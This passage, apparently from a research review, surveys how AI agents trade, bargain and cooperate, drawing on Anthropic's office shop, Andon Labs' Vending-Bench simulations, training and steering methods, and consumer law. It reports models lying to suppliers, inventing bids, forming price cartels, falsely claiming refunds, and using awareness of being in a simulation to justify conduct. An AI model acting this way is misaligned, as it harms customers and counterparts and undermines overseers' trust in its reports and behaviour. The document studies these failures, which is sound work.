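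The models, tools and instructions all changed during the same period, so the results can't show how much each contributed. Anthropic notes that its employees, who were the customers, had also grown tired of pressing for deals, which would have reduced discounts even if Claudius had been as easy to persuade as before.

Employees could still fool Claudius with unsupported claims. One said that a whole part of the company had voted to name the new chief executive "Big Dawg", after a suggestion by a colleague called Mihir. Claudius accepted this, then confused the name with the job and announced that Mihir was now chief executive. Another employee reported seeing people take items without paying. Claudius proposed messaging the unidentified thieves, then tried to hire the employee as a security guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage.

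In another case, an employee proposed agreeing in advance on a price for onions to be bought in January. Seymour Cash offered to lock in 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, with each side compensating the other if the price moved. The agents did not know that a 1958 US law bans such contracts, and they dropped the plan only after another employee told them.

Anthropic then let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* try to break a similar shop in their newsroom, and the reporters found several ways to get things for free. The agent also made purchases with real money. Futurism reports that it started with $1,000 and went broke after ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

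### Shops that compete

Andon Labs has put agents in charge of real machines in several offices, seven of them by the time of its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). It also makes Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model runs a vending machine for a year with the goal of finishing with as much money as possible. The second version adds dishonest suppliers and averages the final balance over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. In another version, the Arena, several models compete at one location and can email one another.

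Models have become much better at buying and selling when others try to manipulate them. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with $8,017 on average, against an earlier best of $5,478. In *Claude Opus 4.6 Escalates Things Quickly*, thezvi quotes Andon Labs, which credits the model's negotiation, pricing and choice of suppliers. The summary page *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* reports that Gemini 3 Pro answered a quote of $1.50 a can by demanding $0.50 to $0.60, while GPT-5.1 trusted suppliers too readily.

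Opus 4.6 also lied to get better prices. According to Claude World, a site that summarised the results, the model falsely told one supplier that it bought from nobody else and got 40% off. It also persuaded three rival models to agree on prices. Andon Labs found similar conduct in two later models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. Across the three models, the lab saw price cartels, false claims about having paid refunds, and the use of a rival's dependence on supplies to dictate its prices. This is almost the opposite of the office shop's fault, which was refunding too quickly.

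In Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the next model, Opus 4.8, showed only one of these behaviours, price-fixing, and did less of it. But it was far easier to cheat. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had, including over $9,000 for a "membership" in a single run, and accepted supplier prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 obtained.

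Some of this may have been forgetfulness. An agent that forgets which supplier cheated it will look more trusting than it is. At its highest reasoning setting, Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7, so it had to compress its memory more than twice as often. It did much better at a lower reasoning setting, though still worse than Opus 4.7.

Claude Fable 5, released soon afterwards, went back to deceiving others. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), it told a supplier about a lower competing quote that didn't exist and planned to make a rival depend on it for stock. It proposed every price agreement in five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. In other simulated businesses, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. A gap at least this large, in either direction, would occur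 by chance about one time in ten.

Even so, Fable 5 finished last of the three in the Arena. GPT-5.5, which did not join a cartel, finished first.

In an Arena contest in July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 were all buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. According to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026), Sol persuaded the other two to charge at least $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14. Andon Labs reports that Arena customers almost always choose the cheapest machine. If they buy 30 bottles a day, three machines charging $2.15 would each sell ten and make a profit of $6.50. A machine charging $2.14 could sell all 30 and make $19.20, while its rivals would sell almost nothing until they responded.

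The rivals were credulous to act on a promise that nothing enforced. But the agreement was a cartel meant to make shoppers pay more, so the betrayal hurt the other sellers and saved their customers a cent a bottle. A principal wouldn't want its agent to join such an agreement, let alone trust the others to keep it.

Sol's trick didn't win it the contest either. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Opus 5 finished first with an average of $11,182. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) adds that Opus 5 invented supplier bids, but cautions that a simulation doesn't prove a model would do the same in a live business. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 often knew they were in a simulation and sometimes used this to justify what they did.

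### What better models have fixed

The table sorts the main failures by fault, counting any failure to look up or compare information as poor search.

| Failure | Fault | In newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Discounts and gifts on request | Generosity, perhaps with poor memory | Much rarer in the office shop by late 2025, though refunds rose |
| Fake awards, reviews and instructions | Credulity | The strongest 2025 models mostly resisted |
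| Unproven claims by office staff | Credulity | Still worked on Sonnet 4 and 4.5 |
| Payments to fraudulent suppliers | Credulity, perhaps with poor memory | Far higher in Opus 4.8 than in Opus 4.7 |
| Trusting a rival to keep a price floor | Credulity | Happened in July 2026 |
| Selling below cost | Poor search | Mostly stopped once the shop's agent could see its costs |
| Taking the first proposal | Poor search | Affected weak and strong 2025 models alike |

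Generosity has fallen the most, but not only because the models are newer. The office shop's tools and instructions also changed. In the simulated shops, a model also has little reason to be kind, since its only goal is to make money and its customers aren't real.

How easily models are deceived has been less predictable, and the reversal in Opus 4.8 has a possible explanation. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward* reports that Anthropic left out training in business skills and robustness against adversarial agents, which it had used for Opus 4.7, because that training had contributed to dishonesty. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 also describes the model as somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several settings, including against prompt injection, before added safeguards closed the gap. The two models differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the omission made Opus 4.8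 easier to cheat.

The training that taught Opus 4.7 to withstand dishonest counterparts may also have taught it to be dishonest itself. But an agent can withstand dishonesty without being dishonest. GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.8 in the Arena while turning down every cartel that Fable 5 proposed.

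## How can an agent cooperate without being exploited?

An agent that cooperates safely cooperates with counterparts that cooperate, stops losing to those that defect, and resumes cooperating when a defector does. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, its strategic fingerprint has high probabilities of cooperating after the opponent cooperates and low ones after the opponent defects. Tit-for-tat fits this pattern, and so does generous tit-for-tat if its forgiveness stays under the safe limit.

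In the prisoner's dilemma, Claude 3 Haiku forgave too many defections, while GPT-4o-mini was slow to resume cooperation after retaliating. In other settings, an agent also has to recognise defection, which may take the form of a false claim or a greedy request.

Developers can train an agent to cooperate without being exploited. Users who can't retrain a model can prompt it or alter its internal activations, and whoever runs a market can change the rules so that participants no longer gain by cheating.

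### Training an agent to reciprocate

Piche and colleagues trained language models with Advantage Alignment, a method some of the team had earlier helped develop for small neural networks. It changes one term in ordinary reinforcement learning.

Ordinary training adjusts the model's weights according to the advantage of each move, which is how much better the agent did from that round onwards than it usually does in the same situation. Write A(t) for the agent's advantage in round t, and π(t) for the probability that the model gave to the move it made. The policy-gradient update moves the weights in the direction

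Σ γ^t · A(t) · ∇ log π(t),

summed over rounds and averaged over many games. The factor ∇ log π(t) is the change in weights that makes the move more likely, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later rounds less weight. Moves with a positive advantage become more likely, and moves with a negative one become less likely. The opponent's score appears nowhere in the formula.

Advantage Alignment replaces A(t) with

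A(t) + β · γ · B(t) · P(t), where P(t) = Σ γ^(t−k) · A(k) over all earlier rounds k.

B(t) is the opponent's advantage in the current round, and P(t) is a running total of the agent's own past advantages, with recent rounds counting most. β sets the strength of the added term, whose sign depends on how the agent has been doing and on whether its move helps the opponent.

| Agent's recent results | A move that helps the opponent | A move that hurts the opponent |
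|---|---|---|
| Good | becomes more likely | becomes less likely |
| Bad | becomes less likely | becomes more likely |

This example uses β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the values that Piche and colleagues used for the prisoner's dilemma, with invented advantages. Cooperating in the second round has an advantage of −1 for the agent and +2 for the opponent. If the first round went well for the agent, with an advantage of +2, the added term is 0.5 × 0.9 × 2 × 1.8 = 1.62. The total is 0.62, so training makes cooperation more likely. If the first round had an advantage of −2, the total is −2.62 and training makes cooperation less likely. Ordinary training would discourage cooperation in both cases because it would use only the −1.

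The method assumes that the opponent tends to choose whatever gives it the highest reward. If the opponent helps the agent and the agent then helps it in return, the opponent benefits from its earlier move and has a reason to repeat it. The method measures this link by multiplying the agent's past advantage by the opponent's present advantage.

Without the factor P(t), the added term would always reward the agent for helping the opponent. That would be close to training on the sum of both scores, which produced the cooperators that greedy agents easily cheated in Trust-and-Split, the coin-splitting game.

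The strength β needs tuning because agents trained with too small a value end up greedy, as in ordinary training. If β is too large, the added term outweighs the agent's incentive to improve its own score, and agents learn to do badly on purpose because the product of two negative advantages is positive. Piche and colleagues chose the smallest value that reliably moved training away from greed in each game. Training also requires access to both players' rewards, but the finished agent plays with only the information an ordinary player would have.

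### What the trained agents did

Piche and colleagues trained eight agents for each game from Qwen-2.5-7B with different random seeds. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents learned tit-for-tat. They cooperated with copies of themselves and with always-cooperate. Against always-defect they lost only the first round, so over ten rounds they would earn 9 points, compared with 10 for constant defection.

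In the bargaining game without messages, two players divide hats, books and balls, and each can see what every item is worth to the other. Their combined payoff is highest when each item goes to whoever values it more. The trained agents achieved about 86% of the full cooperative payoff with one another, and their scores fell only slightly against an opponent that always asks for everything. Piche and colleagues describe the learned strategy as close to grim trigger, because one defection could lead to lasting defection. In one published game, however, the agent retaliated for two rounds and then cooperated again.

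In Trust-and-Split, most of the agents learned to ask for nearly all the coins with a winning hand and almost none with a losing one. They defected almost every time against greedy agents. In round six of one game, the partner took coins it valued less, so in round seven the trained agent asked for all ten despite its losing hand. The partner asked for none in round eight, and in round nine the agent left the coins to the partner again.

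The hardest test was to train a new agent against a fixed copy of the finished one. The same kind of training had taught an agent to lie to GPT-5 nano and GPT-OSS-120B. Against the finished agent, the new one learned to cooperate because it found no other strategy that earned more. But an attacker that finds cooperation profitable early may stop looking for anything better, so the test can't rule out that some lie would work.

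The method failed in two of the eight runs in each of the two splitting games, ending at the greedy payoff. In the failed runs, the models gradually stopped following the required answer format, which slowed training and made its updates less accurate. Training diverged with Olmo, another family of open models. Piche and colleagues also report that the trained agents took some advantage of opponents that cooperate unconditionally, which falls short of the first part of the target.

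All of these experiments used small models, two players and ten rounds, with no accidental moves. Cooperating without being exploited would be much harder in a group of 64 players, where nobody can punish one free-rider without also punishing everyone else.

### Varied opponents

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, February 2026) suggests that the added term may be unnecessary if the agent meets enough different opponents. The learners were small recurrent networks that read the history of a match one round at a time. They played 100-round prisoner's dilemmas with payoffs of 1 each for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 2 for a lone defector and −1 for its victim.

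Each learner played half its matches against another learner and half against a simple program with a randomly chosen strategy and a random chance of opening with cooperation. It had to work out from the moves which kind of opponent it faced. Two different training methods, each rewarding a learner only for its own score, led to cooperation between learners.

Weis and colleagues broke the process into steps to find out why:

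1. They trained a network only against the random programs. It learned to identify each program during the match and switch to the best reply, without any change to its weights.
2. They froze this network and trained a new one against it. The new network learned to extort it, which means rewarding its cooperation just enough to keep it cooperating while taking the larger share. With one training method the extortioner earned about 1.25, more than mutual cooperation pays, and with the other about 0.9.
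3. They let two extortioners train against each other. Each responded to the other's pressure by cooperating more, and training then reinforced the cooperation.

Full training combines all three. The random programs keep the learners adaptable, and adaptable players can push each other towards cooperation.

Without the random programs, the learners ended in mutual defection. When every opponent is another learner, an agent gains little by working out whom it faces, so it never learns to adjust during a match. A partner then can't win its cooperation by rewarding it, so defection is the better move for each. Telling the learners whom they faced also led to mutual defection, because they could learn a separate reply for each known opponent and defect against other learners without adjusting during the match.

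This may explain why Piche and colleagues' language-model agents still became greedy with β set to zero, even when they played half their games against older versions of themselves. Older versions of an agent that is growing greedy are probably too similar to provide the variety.

Weis and colleagues suggest that the approach could scale to large language models, which already adapt to what they read, but they tested only small networks. With one of the two methods, some pairs of extortioners cooperated for a while and then collapsed into defection. The learners also cooperate because others can pressure them, which is a weakness. Weis and colleagues trained an extortioner against the network from the first step, but not against the cooperative agents that came out of the full process, so those agents may be exploitable too.

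### Prompts

Most firms that deploy an agent can't retrain it, but they can prompt it to follow a strategy. Piche and colleagues tried prompting a model to play tit-for-tat. This worked in the prisoner's dilemma, where the model only had to be told which move to open with and to copy the other player after that. The same approach failed in both splitting games.

The prompts for the splitting games also had to define cooperation and defection. In Trust-and-Split, cooperating meant being honest about one's hand and letting the winning hand take the coins, and defecting meant lying about one's hand and asking for all ten coins. A model following this prompt has to check whether the partner's last message was honest about its hand, judge whether the partner's request was greedy, and then choose its own response. The model could go wrong at any step. The prompt also instructed the model to punish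 by lying, which a principal may not want and which is unnecessary because asking for all ten coins is punishment enough.

A persona prompt is even vaguer. Telling an agent to be altruistic may make it kinder to everyone, including defectors. Tewolde and colleagues also note that such prompts work only if users adopt them, and a user who wants to profit from other people's agents has no reason to. Instructions to be tough may not change results at all, as seems to have happened with the aggressive agents in Project Deal.

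Prompts are still useful for the narrow purpose of stating the user's goal, which removes one source of accidental generosity, as it did for Qwen3-235B in the collective-risk game.

### Steering a model's activations

Steering changes a model's activations, the numbers it passes from one layer to the next, without retraining it. Ong and colleagues compared Mistral-Nemo's activations on contrasting prompts to find directions that correspond to personality traits, then added those directions to the activations during play. The agreeable agent they produced this way cooperated with an opponent that always defected at a median rate of 0.44.

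In that experiment, a player serves one year in prison per round if both cooperate, three if both defect, none if it alone defects and five if it alone cooperates. An opponent that always defected against the steered agent would serve about 1.7 years a round, compared with one year if it cooperated, so it would harm the agent without gaining from it. The agent would serve about 3.9 years a round instead of the three it could guarantee by defecting.

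Agreeableness had other effects that a user might want. The unsteered model announced one move and played another in a median of 70% of rounds. The agreeable version did so in no rounds against an altruistic opponent and in 10% against a selfish one. Two agreeable agents together served 60% fewer years than two unsteered ones. But in mixed pairings, agents steered towards agreeableness or conscientiousness consistently got the worst individual results.

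Chojnacki (2025), in *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems*, steered with finer-grained features. He used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations into thousands of features, many of which people can match to a concept. He added one feature at a time to three small models, including Google's Gemma-2B. Each model saw one of the 64 possible histories of a three-round prisoner's dilemma and chose a fourth move.

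A feature linked to good-faith negotiation lowered the average probability of defecting by 28 percentage points. The probability was 22% when Chojnacki added a feature linked to sacrifice and 69% when he subtracted it. Features for the colour words "green" and "blue", which the prompt used as names for the two moves, also had large effects. He included these as a check on the method, but they show that an agent's moves can change without a change in anything like a motive.

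His averages cover every history, from three rounds of mutual cooperation to three betrayals in a row. A lower average could mean that the model reciprocates more, or just that it is easier to cheat. Cheating becomes less attractive only if the gap between the agent's reciprocity and its forgiveness widens. For Ong and colleagues' steered agent, which forgave about three quarters of a random opponent's defections, this gap was at most about a quarter. To protect against exploitation, steering would have to make the model cooperate more after cooperation and less after defection. Neither study tried this, though a system could in principle apply the steering only after the opponent has cooperated.

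### Changing the rules

CoopEval, by Tewolde and colleagues, changes the game rather than the agent, unlike the measures described so far. Six models that mostly defected in one-shot social dilemmas played the same four dilemmas under five arrangements. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3, all told to maximise their own points.

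The next table gives the average payoff on a scale where 0% is what players get if all defect and 100% is what they get if all cooperate. The last column shows the result after a simulation in which users keep switching to whichever models score best.

| Arrangement | Average over all pairings | After users switch models |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot game, unchanged | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
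| Reputation: partner's own record | 32% | not calculated |
| Reputation: also the records of the partner's past partners | 23% | not calculated |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all of these arrangements can support full cooperation between selfish players, though the result is weaker for the simpler kind of reputation. They also note that everybody defecting remains an equilibrium under every arrangement. The large differences in the middle column come from how well the models used the arrangements. That column is more relevant to a principal whose agent deals with today's mixture of models, because the last column describes a population from which weak models have disappeared.

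Repetition protects a cooperative agent only if its partner will probably return and the players don't know which round is last. In these matches, the chance of another round was 80%. A selfish agent can avoid retaliation by defecting when it expects the relationship to end, or by moving on to a new victim. The prompts also showed only the last three rounds, so an agent that cheated and then cooperated for three rounds would appear to have a clean record.

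In a reputation system, players change partners every round and rely on a public record of what each new partner did before. For this to work, records have to be accurate and players have to act on them. The models defected 80 to 100% of the time against partners that had just defected, but they cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the last round than with partners that had no history. An agent that could return under a new name would therefore be better off than one with a record of cooperating.

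An agent that sees only a partner's past moves also can't tell punishment from cheating. If agent A refuses to cooperate with a known cheat, A's record shows a defection, and A's next partner may punish A for it. The records of A's past partners should solve this by showing whom A was punishing, but adding them lowered payoffs in the experiment, possibly because the models handled the longer history badly.

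A mediator is a third party that moves for any player who delegates to it, and it announces in advance what it will do. In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its victim gets 0. Suppose the mediator promises to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect for a player that delegates alone. If its partner delegates, a player gets 2 by delegating and at most 1 by refusing. If its partner doesn't, delegating has the same result as defecting. Delegating is therefore never worse than defecting, and a player that delegates can't be exploited.

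Agents can cooperate safely by delegating to a mediator, but everybody has to trust the mediator and it needs the power to act for the players. In CoopEval, the players proposed mediators and voted on them, and delegating was an equilibrium under 80 to 89% of the proposals in the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game. Proposals were worse in the other two games. GPT-4o often didn't delegate to the winning mediator and earned only 24% of the cooperative payoff. A selfish agent could exploit the others by getting them to accept a badly designed mediator or by controlling the mediator.

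Contracts attach payments to moves. In the same prisoner's dilemma, suppose both players agree that a lone defector pays its victim 2. The defector then ends up with 1 and the victim with 2. Cooperating now earns 2 and defecting earns 1, whatever the partner does, so each player does better by cooperating. Both players have to accept the contract before it takes effect, because earlier theoretical work shows that one-sided promises of payment don't produce cooperation in this game.

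Contracts also need someone who can observe the moves and collect the money. A selfish agent can propose unfair terms, cheat on something the contract doesn't mention, or refuse to sign, which returns both players to mutual defection. In the CoopEval averages, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned 114% of the cooperative payoff under contracts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 56%, though Claude's figure varied widely. Gemini's gains above 100% must have come from other players, through either the payments or defection. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too nice in this setting, so a contract doesn't protect a generous agent that accepts unfair terms.

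### Gossip among agents

Reputation doesn't require an official record if agents tell one another how their partners behaved. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* with a donation game in which no two agents meet twice. One agent in each pair can pay a cost c to give the other a larger benefit b. The recipient then posts a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. In the next round, the two switch roles and get new partners.

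An agent that refuses to give saves c now, but if the message warns others, the next donor may refuse too, and the agent loses b one round later. Cooperation can therefore be in the agent's interest if γ, the weight it gives to the next round relative to this one, is at least c/b. The experiments used γ = 0.99. The table shows the share of rounds in which donors gave, averaged over five runs.

| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
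|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, no reasoning | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |

In over a third of rounds without gossip, GPT-4o mini gave even though giving could bring it nothing. When the game had a known last round, most of the reasoning models refused to give even with gossip, as theory predicts, while some chat models kept giving.

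Zhu and colleagues then added attackers. In one test, an agent always defected and posted nothing, and the others gave it less and less as reports about it accumulated. In another test, two agents always defected, praised each other and criticised everyone else. For most models, the honest agents still earned more on average than the two attackers, because they compared public reports with their own experience and discounted the false ones.

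In an honest community, a defector can't stop its victims from reporting it. Gossip fails if most agents lie or ignore the reports, and a larger group of colluders might discredit honest agents. A defector could also start again under a new name, as it could with official records. Reports need to be clear and to reach whoever meets the defector next. In one experiment, cooperation dropped sharply when the messages were replaced with a 1 or a 0 that had no agreed meaning.

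Gossip produced far more cooperation in this donation game than public records did in CoopEval, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to attribute the difference to gossip. The donation game is simpler than most of CoopEval's games, its agents valued future payoffs more, and refusing to give could hurt a donor in the next round.

### What toughness costs

Strict retaliation lowers both players' scores after an honest mistake, even in a short match. Suppose two agents play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma under the standard payoffs, and one defects by accident in round three. Without the accident, each would score 30. With it, two tit-for-tat players score 26 each, and two grim-trigger players score 17 each. Advantage Alignment produced both kinds of behaviour, in games where nobody made a mistake. Training with occasional errors might teach an agent to forgive a little.

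An agent loses even more by defecting first. Over ten rounds, tit-for-tat scores 30 with a partner that plays the same way and 9 against always-defect. An agent that always defects scores 14 and 10 against the same two opponents. Opening with cooperation therefore gains 16 points with each reciprocating partner and loses one with each defector, so it scores better on average unless about 94% or more of opponents are defectors. The advantage disappears in very short matches.

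The main drawback of tough bargaining is lost deals, as happened with the colder agents in the table sale. Making an agent less credulous has less of a downside, because an honest seller loses nothing when a buyer's agent checks its claims. GPT-OSS-120B could have rejected the claim that scissors beat rock and still left the coins to every partner that actually held the winning hand.

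## What follows for agents that act for people?

A firm that lets an agent buy parts or settle complaints needs to know whether the weaknesses in these experiments would cost it money. Most of the experiments were games with a few fixed moves and payoffs, and those games had often appeared in the models' training text.

### Do the results carry over?

A model that recognises the prisoner's dilemma may repeat the textbook answer, so a firm can learn little from it about how the model would treat a supplier. Llama-3-8B mostly defected until researchers removed the game's name from the prompt. A model may also work out that it is in a test, as Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 often did in Andon Labs' simulated businesses, and it may behave differently with real customers.

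When researchers disguised the game, most models' cooperative strategies lost more ground to aggressive ones. The plain game may therefore make agents look safer than they are. Trials with real goods, such as Project Deal, come closer to deployment, but Anthropic points out that it did not make that market especially competitive or adversarial, and the traders were volunteers dealing with colleagues. The trial shows that a weak agent loses money even when nobody sets out to cheat it, and a hostile trader might take much more.

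Simple games also leave out contracts, refunds and courts. These protect a trusting agent only if it uses them. Take again the delegate that buys a used machine, and suppose it pays 80 to a seller who values a working machine at 60. An honest seller gains 20. A seller who delivers a broken machine worth 10 gains 70, but has to return the 80 if the buyer's agent claims a refund. If the agent claims with probability r, and the seller never gets the broken machine back, the cheat expects

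70 − 80r,

which exceeds 20 whenever r is below 5/8. An agent that lets more than three such cases in eight go makes cheating profitable, although the law is on its side. (Reputation and repeat business would lower the number of claims it needs to make.) Refund rights can also hurt a soft agent that is selling, as they did in Anthropic's office shop.

### The same game in different units

Results also shift with details that should not matter. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had five models play ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against copies of themselves. The prompt described a criminal interrogation with penalties to minimise. Each player got a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 0 and the other player got 10. The researchers then multiplied all four penalties by the same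 constant, using ten constants from 0.01 to 1,000.

Multiplying all the penalties by the same factor doesn't change the incentives, so a player that cares only about its penalties should behave the same way at every scale. None of the five models did, across 10,000 matches in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic.

The researchers also gave each player a one-line personality, either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". The last two columns of the table show the change in the cooperation rate, in percentage points, from the "selfish" line to the "cooperative" one. The small scales are those where no penalty exceeded 1.

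| Model | Lowest cooperation rate at any scale | Highest | Effect of "cooperative", small scales | Effect of "cooperative", larger scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.1% | 45.2% | −22.2 | +20.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% | 68.0% | −13.5 | +1.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.2% | 87.2% | −45.6 | +22.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.9% | 49.4% | −91.1 | −67.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% | 91.0% | −44.1 | −30.3 |

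Grok 4.20 has both the lowest and the highest rate in the table, so a benchmark could rank it last or first of the five depending on the units. Most of the change came at the small end of the range, which could matter for an agent that handles small unit prices, such as electricity at a fraction of a pound per kilowatt-hour. Nobody has tested whether the effect appears in price negotiations.

More strangely, Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 cooperated less when given a persona that told them to be cooperative, at every scale. One guess is that they took a "cooperative" suspect in a police interrogation to be one who confesses, which betrays the partner. That would not explain why the effect in Claude and Gemini changes direction with the size of the numbers. Han and colleagues list several possible causes, including differences in developers' training and how models represent fractions, but their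 design can't separate these causes.

Within each model, sensitivity to scale differed about twofold between languages. Part of this difference may come from a mistake in the prompts, because the Arabic and Chinese versions listed penalties and then told the model to maximise its reward.

Han and colleagues also measured how strongly each model responded to its partner's last move and how strongly it repeated its own. All five models repeated their own moves more than they responded to their partner's. The personas may account for some of this, because the analysis pools players who had opposite instructions, and a player that sticks to its instruction will look repetitive. With its own last move held constant, Qwen3-235B cooperated less after its partner had cooperated than after its partner had defected, which gives a selfish partner no reason to cooperate.

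The study shows that a cooperation rate measured with one prompt poorly predicts the rate with another, but it does not measure exploitation because the models interacted only with copies of themselves. The kinds of weakness carry over between settings better than the percentages do. For example, agents have believed false claims in a coin-splitting game, in simulated markets and in a real office shop.

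### Testing the parts

If results vary this much with the prompt, another prisoner's dilemma experiment will add little. Researchers could instead measure separately the abilities and habits that make an agent exploitable, then run full simulations to check whether those measurements predict which agents lose money. Useful things to measure include whether the agent keeps private information private, how well it judges which counterparts deserve trust, and whether it does anything to penalize cheating.

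A tester can check one ability across dozens of unrelated tasks, so the result depends less on any one story or set of numbers, and the tasks need not look like a famous game. Testing abilities separately also helps distinguish kindness from incompetence. If a model cooperates because it has not worked out that defection would benefit it, its good behaviour is falsely reassuring, since a stronger version may defect. Complicated simulations hide this difference because general reasoning ability affects everything in them.

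To test whether a buying agent is gullible, a tester could make the same unsupported claim in many wordings, with and without giving the agent a way to check it. To test whether it is generous, the tester could tell it the lowest price the seller would accept and see whether it still overpaid. To test its bargaining skill, the tester could withhold that price and compare what the agent pays with what a competent human buyer pays.

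This approach could miss an ability that nobody thought to list, or a problem caused by several faults together. If an agent forgets which supplier cheated it, even a little trust is enough for it to be cheated again, yet its results on separate tests of memory and trust might each look acceptable. Full simulations would still be necessary to catch such cases.

### Whose money is it?

Most people would admire someone who pays a struggling seller more than the asking price with his own money, but a purchasing manager who does this with an employer's money is giving away something that isn't his. Under agency law, a person who acts for someone else, the principal, has a duty to stay within his authority and serve the principal's interests. A language model is not a legal person and can't owe that duty, but if it pays 95 for a machine it could have bought for 80, the principal still loses 15.

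In its research paper *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces consumer law, describes the risk that an agent is not a "faithful servant". Its main worry is that a provider will steer people towards products that are more profitable for the provider. An agent might overpay a seller because it is kind, because it haggles badly, or because its provider earns a commission, and these causes are hard to tell apart from the price alone.

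Principals don't always want the lowest price, though. One Project Deal participant told Claude that the other traders were his coworkers, so he wanted them to think of him as nice and "not a haggler", and he wanted to help people take up hobbies. An agent that bargained hard with a colleague over another $3 would have served him badly. Another participant's agent offered a free day with her dog, and a colleague accepted. Both kinds of generosity were within the agents' authority because the principals had chosen them.

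When both agents are tough, they can also fail to reach deals that would benefit both principals. The buyer of the machine would pay up to 100 and the seller would accept as little as 60, which leaves 40 to share. If each agent insists on at least 25, the buyer's agent refuses any price above 75 and the seller's agent refuses any below 85. No deal is possible, and each principal misses out on the 20 it would have gained from an even split. When the agents still reach a deal, a tougher agent only moves money from one principal to the other.

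A concession is defensible when it gains the principal something, such as a deal that would otherwise fail or a supplier worth keeping, or when the principal has asked for it. Without instructions on this, an agent should by default deal fairly but avoid concessions that gain the principal nothing. A deployer can't rely on a single line of the prompt to enforce this. Instructions about negotiating style made little detectable difference in Project Deal, and in the payoff study the word "cooperative" often had the opposite of its intended effect.

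### What developers tell their models

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave, makes much the same distinction. Claude's principals are Anthropic, the businesses that build on the model and the users. Everyone else in a conversation, including other AI agents, is a non-principal, whose instructions Claude should treat as information and need not obey. In a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests. It should be courteous to other agents that are courteous in return, and may become suspicious of one that proves hostile.

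This amounts to a verbal form of conditional cooperation. It rules out both giving things to the counterpart at the user's expense and lying to get a better price. Claude has not always behaved this way. In Andon Labs' simulations, Opus 4.6 and Fable 5 both lied to suppliers to get better prices.

OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, ranks sources of instructions by authority. Text that reaches the model through web pages, files or tools has no authority by default, so the model shouldn't follow orders that a seller puts in a product description. For longer tasks, the Model Spec expects the assistant to stay within a scope the user has agreed to and to take care over harmful or irreversible side effects.

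Both documents cover false orders more fully than false facts. A rule against obeying strangers would stop a message that poses as a system instruction, but a model can follow that rule perfectly and still accept a false claim, such as that scissors beat rock. Neither company specifies how much a model should concede in a bargain, so that depends on the prompt and on habits from training.

### Who bears the loss?

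Courts have had few chances to rule on such cases. In the best-known one, Air Canada's website chatbot told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after booking. The airline refused to pay and argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument in February 2024. IBTimes Australia's *AI Safety for Business*, an opinion piece by a lawyer, connects the ruling to an old maxim of agency law, that whoever acts through another acts personally. The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions apply only to the parties, but a shop whose agent promises discounts too freely should expect customers to cite the ruling.

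In the UK, a business is responsible for its AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company built the agent, according to the CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026). A business that breaks consumer law could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and might have to compensate customers. The CMA asks businesses to test agents before use, have people check their decisions, and fix problems quickly. The guidance protects customers from a firm's agent but doesn't protect the firm when its agent gives refunds to people who aren't entitled to them.

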